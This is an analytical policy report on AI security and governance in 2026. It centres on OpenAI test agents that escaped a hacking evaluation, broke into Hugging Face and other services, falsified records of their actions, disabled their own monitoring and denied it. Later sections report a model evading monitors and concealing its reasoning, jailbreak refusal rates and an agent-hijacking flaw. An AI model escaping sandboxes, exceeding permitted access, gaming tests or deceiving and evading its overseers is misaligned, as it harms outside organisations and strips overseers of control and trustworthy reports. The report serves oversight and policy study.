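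Neither case involved model weights, and most of the protections for weights would have done little to prevent them. A limit on outgoing data can catch someone copying a terabyte, but a design document is tiny and a conversation may not touch the network. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the approach of the earlier report to this kind of knowledge, meaning the techniques and design choices that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes five security levels for protecting it.

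Knowledge of how to train better models is spread across code, messages, experiments and people's memories, so a company can't lock it in one place. A rival state that stole it would still need the computing power to train a model, so this kind of theft is less immediately dangerous than the loss of a finished model that can hack. But the knowledge could be more valuable in the long run, because the state could also use it to build later models.

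The frameworks and laws focus much more on weights than on research methods. SB 53's publication duty mentions unreleased weights but not research methods. Requiring equally strict protection for methods would be a mistake, since researchers have to talk to each other to make progress, including on safety. But companies could hold sensitive meetings only in designated rooms and regularly search those rooms for devices, without slowing research much.

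## When a company's own AI agents break into other systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Security plans and reporting laws are mostly written for companies that are the victims of a break-in. Because OpenAI was the source of this one, neither its procedures nor the law clearly specified who should stop the agents and who should be told.

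### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find flaws in software and build working attacks on them. The company uses the results of such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. Each agent was supposed to attack a practice target on its own and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

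Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed during the incident. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They left messages for one another on a shared internal service, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face using accidentally published credentials and previously unknown flaws.

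OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this, according to the company's August technical report. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline, and staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut the service down, closed the known routes and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

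Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which AI model the intruder had used, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

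OpenAI's own decisive alert came on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to part of its research systems. The company connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face on 20 July. This was nine days after the first intrusion and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in publicly.

The June alert is probably the most troubling part of this history. OpenAI's monitoring had worked, and people had correctly traced the activity to the test, but they let the test continue, a failure that more alarms would not have fixed.

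### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

In its first notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It called the incident unprecedented and said its own security team had discovered the activity. A week later it added that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, a research prototype it never meant to release.

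The first notice did not mention the warnings in May and June. OpenAI disclosed them on 26 August, and also said that the monitors it ran on many of its training runs had not covered this test. These monitors are AI systems that check an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI calculated that the monitors' current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is encouraging, although staff would still have had to act on the alert.

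Five weeks is a reasonable time to investigate something this complicated, and disclosing preliminary findings within a day was better than waiting. But the July notice on its own gave too favourable an impression of OpenAI's oversight.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited the evaluation group METR to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions.

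The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents had attacked a real company mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. As METR understood it, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

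METR also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded to a small extent in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This matters for future investigations because the transcripts are the main evidence of what agents did.

The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so it left out the earlier warnings and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

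METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but any investigator who needs a company's invitation will face the same pressure.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that investigators conducting a thorough independent investigation would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Interviews with the responders who let the test continue in June would be especially useful, since the agents' transcripts cannot show why they did so.

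### The Medicare breach and other incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning a crackdown on AI.

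The delay would have been serious even if the agent had taken nothing. Until the government knew about the breach, its staff had no reason to check what the agent had accessed, close the route it had used or decide whether to warn patients.

On 28 July OpenAI had written that its review was turning up other cases and that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services. Whether it kept that promise in Australia depends on when it found the June breach. If its staff knew in July, they left a foreign government uninformed for at least a month, and OpenAI would need to fix how it discloses breaches. If they found out only in September, OpenAI had failed for more than two months to notice that its agent had entered a government health system, and it would need to fix its monitoring.

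By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The dates could mean that its controls improved after July, or just that it had not yet reviewed much of the later months. In a disclosure framework adopted on 16 September, OpenAI promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

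Anthropic has had this problem too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* noted that its Claude models had entered three outside organisations. Anthropic had left its test environments online by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. This makes the case less alarming as evidence of what the models can do, but no less serious for the organisations they entered.

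The number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks for them and how much it publishes, as well as on how its agents behave. OpenAI's long list is therefore weak evidence that its agents behave worse than its competitors'.

### Which reporting rules applied

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. O’Melveny, a law firm, lists four kinds:

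- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring

The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the developer believes there is an imminent threat of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025). From January 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an anonymised report each year. According to the bill's text, reproduced by Sidley, large developers must also give the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Companies do not have to tell the victim under any of these requirements.

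OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

The deception category is harder to dismiss. The statute covers deception only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. ExploitGym tests hacking, not whether agents deceive OpenAI. METR published its evidence of falsified records 16 days after Snow spoke. But the falsifications were small and the agents were trying to pass a test, so it would be hard to prove that the falsifications materially raised the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Snow was probably right about the law, which suggests that the law is too narrow.

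State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California made a mistake by settling for that narrower law after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 1047 would have required reports within 72 hours when a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. OpenAI has since also asked California to widen SB 53.

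The EU's rules come closer to covering these incidents. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, a company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act defines a serious incident more narrowly, as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights.

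It is debatable whether the Code covered the July attack. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI never put on the EU market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, was also involved. In any case, the AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August. Neither of OpenAI's public notices mentions a report to the AI Office.

Ordinary breach notification laws require whoever holds the data to report a breach. Under EU data protection law, an organisation must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. California and Australia also place the duty on the holder, with different deadlines. This makes sense for criminal intruders, who will never report themselves, but it works badly when the intruder is a company's AI agent, because that company may be the only one that knows about the breach.

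The timeline shows how these rules fitted the two cases.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to 27 June | OpenAI staff see agents online without permission, then receive an alert | None found here for near misses |
| June | An agent breaches the Medicare portal | Falls on the Australian data holder, which doesn't know |
| 11–16 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which stops them and tells the public | Hugging Face has 72 hours to tell EU regulators if personal data is at risk |
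| 20–21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, then the public | No clear duty to tell either |
| 25 July | Five days have passed since OpenAI made the connection | Initial report due to the AI Office, if the Code applies |
| 4 August | 15 days have passed | Report would be due to California if SB 53 applied; the state says it doesn't |
| September | The Australian government is told | SB 53 sets no deadline for telling a victim |

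A bill before Congress would have left much the same gap. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of their examples. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a structured test, so the bill might not have required a report of it. The draft dated from three days before Hugging Face's disclosure, which probably explains why its wording doesn't clearly cover the attack.

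A better rule would apply whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, whatever the developer was doing at the time. It would also require the developer to tell the system's owner directly. The developer can send this warning before it understands how the agent got in.

### California's lawsuit

California opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's non-profit and business arms, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Mint, this was the first lawsuit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

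The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. The choice is understandable, since a state official had already said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The older laws also let courts order changes, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines. The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it sue over business practices that break other laws.

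The unfair competition claim covers both what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did. California alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor continuously as its own *Preparedness Framework* described, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI did not designate that document as its framework under SB 53, so a broken promise in it may be easier to challenge as a misleading statement under the older unfair competition law.

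This looks like the stronger of the two claims. OpenAI has already admitted that it missed early signs and that its reasoning monitors did not cover the test. The dispute will probably be about exactly what the company promised and whether its words were likely to mislead people.

To prove its nuisance claim, California has to show harm to a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI could reply, correctly, that hacking tests are valuable because a company can't choose safeguards without knowing what a model can do. But this defends testing in general, and California is objecting to how OpenAI did it. A better defence might be that the known intrusions are over and OpenAI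 has changed its controls. California would then need to show a continuing danger.

According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents "over 80 times" in tests. Bonta's public statement called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK pointed out that these were the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. If the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October are among them, the public then had descriptions of fewer than a quarter of the incidents.

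California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, OpenAI gave METR's researchers, who had no legal power, much better access to evidence about its agents than it gave the state.

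The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face. In the report, OpenAI wrote that its own alert on 19 July led it to contact Hugging Face the next day. The difference affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for its monitoring, but on either account it recognised the attack days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

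California seeks court-ordered changes, the profits from the disputed conduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that the complaint attributes to the agents, they would owe $88 million. Even $88 million would probably matter less than an order letting a judge supervise how OpenAI runs its tests.

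OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and would keep working with Bonta's office (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's disclosure partly supports OpenAI's objection that the lawsuit singles it out, but other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. No court has ruled on either claim.

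### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI announced changes to its sandboxes, monitoring, training and incident response, but outsiders have confirmed little about them. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account of the attack and suggest improvements, but that is different from testing the finished controls. METR did not examine the changes.

| Announced change | Evidence from outside OpenAI |
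|---|---|
| More isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access | No test results in the METR report |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | No test results in the METR report |
| Training agents to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible | No test results in the METR report |
| Clearer rules on who can stop a test, with a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm in the most severe cases | No outside account of how staff use them |
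| Help for Hugging Face with its investigation and defences | Confirmed in part: its chief executive thanked OpenAI for collaborating |
| More open disclosure of incidents | Confirmed in part: OpenAI has published cases, but California says it is withholding others |

The 30-minute rule deals most directly with what went wrong in June. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish that the alert is false, so being unsure is no longer a reason to continue. The rule will be hardest to follow when a pause would delay a release. OpenAI has not published figures on how often staff have used it.

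OpenAI also reported that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym when given the instructions and tools used in ChatGPT. This suggests that its ordinary safeguards help a lot, but OpenAI had left them out to measure what the models could do without them. Monitoring is more useful for such tests because it can catch an escape without making the model look less capable than it is.

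But in October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press noted in its report on the lawsuit. In two cases the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the controls, and one agent then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The 30-minute limit starts only when an alert reaches a person, so OpenAI needs at least one monitor that its agents cannot switch off.

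## Who may use models that can hack, and government testing before release

Companies restrict their best hacking models because the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might ask this before releasing a program, but a thief who had copied the program from someone else's server could send the same request and files, then use the list of flaws to break in.

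A model can't distinguish a developer checking a program for flaws from a thief hoping to exploit them by the request alone. If it refuses, the developer may release the program with its flaws, but if it answers, it may help the thief. Companies therefore also consider who the user is and what else they have asked. Since June 2026, the US government has also wanted a say in who gets access, at least in who gets the strongest models first.

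### How OpenAI vets users

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. At first, individuals verified their identities through an automated check, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed even fewer restrictions could apply to an invitation-only programme. In April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By September OpenAI was calling the scheme Daybreak Access, with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

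An individual who wants Daybreak Blue first needs a paid account protected by a physical security key, a small device whose login secret nobody can copy to another machine. The key makes an approved account much harder to steal. The applicant then has to pass identity checks, which include a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI doesn't accept applicants under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Organisations go through a separate process.

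Each tier reduces refusals only on certain models. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Access | Models that refuse less | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | None | None |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Approval as an individual or through an organisation |
| Daybreak Red | Also GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber | Approval for the higher tier |
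| Daybreak Red with GPT-6 Cyber | Also GPT-6 Cyber | Separate approval for the model; software can connect to it only from internet addresses on an approved list |

Approved users also have to switch Daybreak on, or they get the standard safeguards. They may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. An identity check can't show whether they have permission, so OpenAI has to rely partly on monitoring to catch an approved user who attacks someone else.

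*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes how that monitoring worked in June. A fast filter scanned every conversation for material related to attacks. On the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, a second filter monitored the model's internal activity as it wrote, and could pause an answer until a separate reasoning model decided whether to release it. Suspicious behaviour could also lead to an automated review of the user's other conversations, then a manual one, and finally a suspension or ban. For Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations, which should help against attackers who split a job into harmless-looking parts.

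Users can lose access without doing anything suspicious. Someone who turns off the required account security loses approval and has to verify their identity again. OpenAI also removed some Daybreak Blue users because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but those users had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of approval. Support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Fraudsters would exploit detailed explanations, but OpenAI could still let rejected defenders appeal to someone who can correct mistakes.

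### What the other companies offer

Anthropic started with much tighter limits. In April it gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release widely. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this limited release with OpenAI's plan that month to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic has since expanded Glasswing.

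Google and Microsoft have mostly offered defenders specialised tools. In 2025 Google gave selected researchers and organisations access to Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model. Microsoft sells Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams, and has been testing MDASH, its system for finding flaws in code, with a few customers. A tool built to scan a customer's own code is harder to use against someone else than a general model that accepts any instruction, but less useful when defenders face something unexpected. Microsoft also sells Astra through Azure, so OpenAI's restrictions have to work there too.

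### Wide access or tight access

The main argument for wide access is that attackers will soon have similar models anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking ability similar to that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Restricting a model therefore gives defenders a few months at best, and they can use that time only if they have access to the model. A list of 40 organisations will leave out nearly every small hospital and volunteer software project.

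The main argument for tight access is that a few dishonest users could do a lot of damage. If OpenAI approved 5,000 people and one in a thousand meant harm, five attackers would have models with fewer restrictions, and each could search for zero-days in many products. Wide access also does little for open-source software while its maintainers patch far fewer flaws than are reported to them. Companies that own their code are in a better position, because the people who find a flaw can often fix it themselves.

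OpenAI's tiers seem a sensible compromise, since many people can use the weaker models while only a few can use the ones able to build an attack without help. How well this works depends on the monitoring, because a determined criminal may be able to pass an identity check or recruit somebody who can.

Safeguards can also fail defenders when they most need help. Incident responders have complained that AI models refused to assist them during a real attack. This is plausible because a responder has to paste in the intruder's commands and ask what they do, which looks much like planning an attack. Vetting helps only those who applied in advance. Even an approved user who loses every way of signing in has to wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key.

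OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more of this trouble at launch than it eventually wants. It warned that they might stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops, which could be a serious problem for a company that has automated part of its defence. A faster route for known response teams would remove much of the problem without loosening restrictions for everyone.

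### How OpenAI rates the danger

OpenAI decides how tightly to restrict a model partly by rating its hacking ability against the High and Critical thresholds in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can build zero-day attacks on many well-protected systems or carry out new kinds of attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at High. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but never produced a working one.

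OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen some of the answers in training. The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. All were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol on this version too, and used two zero-days that nobody had told it about.

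Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can do what OpenAI fears on at least some important systems. Whether it can do so on "many" is a matter of judgement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation using real software and hardware, found that Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher rating, because underrating the model could have weakened safeguards and had much worse consequences than overrating it.

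OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating, having concluded that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough. It gave access first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in 12 of these requests still got past the model's own training, so the other filters are very important.

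A Critical model might also attack something without being asked. OpenAI tested this with decoys based on the Hugging Face incident. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But in late September AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be true because the tests gave the models different opportunities to attack, which suggests that no single test can establish how a model will behave.

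Monitoring may not fully make up for this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

### The UK test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The test simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network's protections include automated security software, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators.

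Unlike AISI's earlier tests, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details. The testers gave it only the goal of recovering the stored form of an administrator's password, which would let it control the Windows computers in the research department.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
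|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Both Astra models formed theories about the defences, tested them with experiments and built their own tools. None of AISI's earlier tests had produced this behaviour.

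Progress had been very fast. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network. AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

The new result has several limits, most of which AISI published itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) listed them:

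- The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public.
- No security team was watching the network or responding.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.
- A wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge.

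The router error matters most because it means the test measured what the models could do once inside a network, which is easier than breaking in from outside. But Sol probably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the comparison between the models is still sound. AISI also thinks the models can do more than the test showed, since better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve their results.

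The National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. It also said the simulated network may be safer than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre advised organisations to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them.

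OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks when the results came out. It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew the results when it decided to release the model, or whether they changed anything.

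Government testing can also go wrong. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through a software supplier, and it has tightened the security of its test systems. A government laboratory that runs such tests needs to isolate them at least as well as the company that developed the model does.

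### US testing by agreement

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the two older ones to match the Trump administration's priorities.

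The agreements are voluntary and cover tests before and after release. Companies often supply a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

These evaluations can improve products as well as measure danger. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user. The flaws initially seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them, but CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user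 on websites where they had logged in. This is good evidence that outside testers with early access can find flaws a company has missed.

CAISI's weakness is its lack of independence. No law makes it permanent, so an administration could change its job or close it. Collin Burns, its director in spring 2026, lasted four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

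### What the executive order added

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, issued in June, moved the most sensitive part of this work towards the intelligence agencies. It directed officials to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and set a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only consulted on the system's design.

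A developer that takes part can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The public release might come weeks or months after that. The order gives officials no power to extend the 30 days or block a release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. This could get a strong model to organisations a company might overlook, such as the rural hospitals and local utilities the order mentions elsewhere. But it also gives officials influence over who gets a valuable product first. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that it could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive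 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order's clause against licensing covers only what Section 3 authorises, according to the text in the Federal Register. The clause doesn't restrict powers the government has under other laws.

### What has happened since August

The White House announced on 3 August that its framework for testing AI models was finished. It would not release the document or say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

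There is no clear public record of which models the NSA has designated, or of any release that the government delayed or changed under the framework. The best-documented interventions predate the framework.

| Model | What happened in 2026 | US government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic disabled both on 12 June; the government eased its restrictions on 30 June | Export controls, which Anthropic had to obey |
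| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Limited release on 26 June, wider release in July | Asked for the delay and approved early customers |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI paused some work in August and released the model on 3 September | OpenAI had promised to test it with government agencies; no findings published |

Astra is the most likely candidate for a review under the framework, since OpenAI's own tests rated it above every earlier model. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it, which was enough time for a government review. But OpenAI presented the delay as its own decision and did not mention the framework when it explained the release. It is unclear whether the government tested Astra, or how thoroughly.

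The administration has been more open about the separate AI safety accord that six companies signed in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described the accord as a move towards a lighter approach. On 3 December the White House announced that the signers would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and the public can at least check whether they meet both deadlines.

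### The argument over secrecy

The government has good reason to keep the test itself secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could also learn from the questions which kinds of attack worry the United States. Semafor argued that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence, and that the government would naturally want to keep this private.

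Companies and the public have reason to be more cautious because the NSA, which sets the threshold, also breaks into foreign systems. A model that finds zero-days could be useful to it in both jobs. The order requires protections for developers' intellectual property and limits on how the government uses the models, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't see what those limits are.

Critics compare the framework to a secret safety test for cars or medicines, which would give the public little reason for confidence. A coalition from the left and right has called for the framework to be published. Smaller developers also complain that they don't know the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, while the biggest companies had read the rules. Politico's sources said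 the reviews would cover only the top models from American developers. Many smaller companies may therefore never need a review, but they can't plan for a threshold they don't know.

The critics have the better argument about the framework document. According to Constantin, only the tests and thresholds are classified, so officials could publish the procedure without revealing the test questions. They could also list the models they reviewed and how long each review took. AISI published its test's design, results and mistakes without giving attackers a usable method, which suggests that governments can often disclose how they test models without compromising safety.

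### How voluntary it is

Companies can formally refuse to take part, but the events of June gave them a strong reason to cooperate. According to Kahn (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disputed the order but disabled both models for everyone.

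Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners at launch. Two White House offices had requested the limit, according to Quartz (2026), and chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but objected to the process becoming the "long-term default". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected such severe restrictions.

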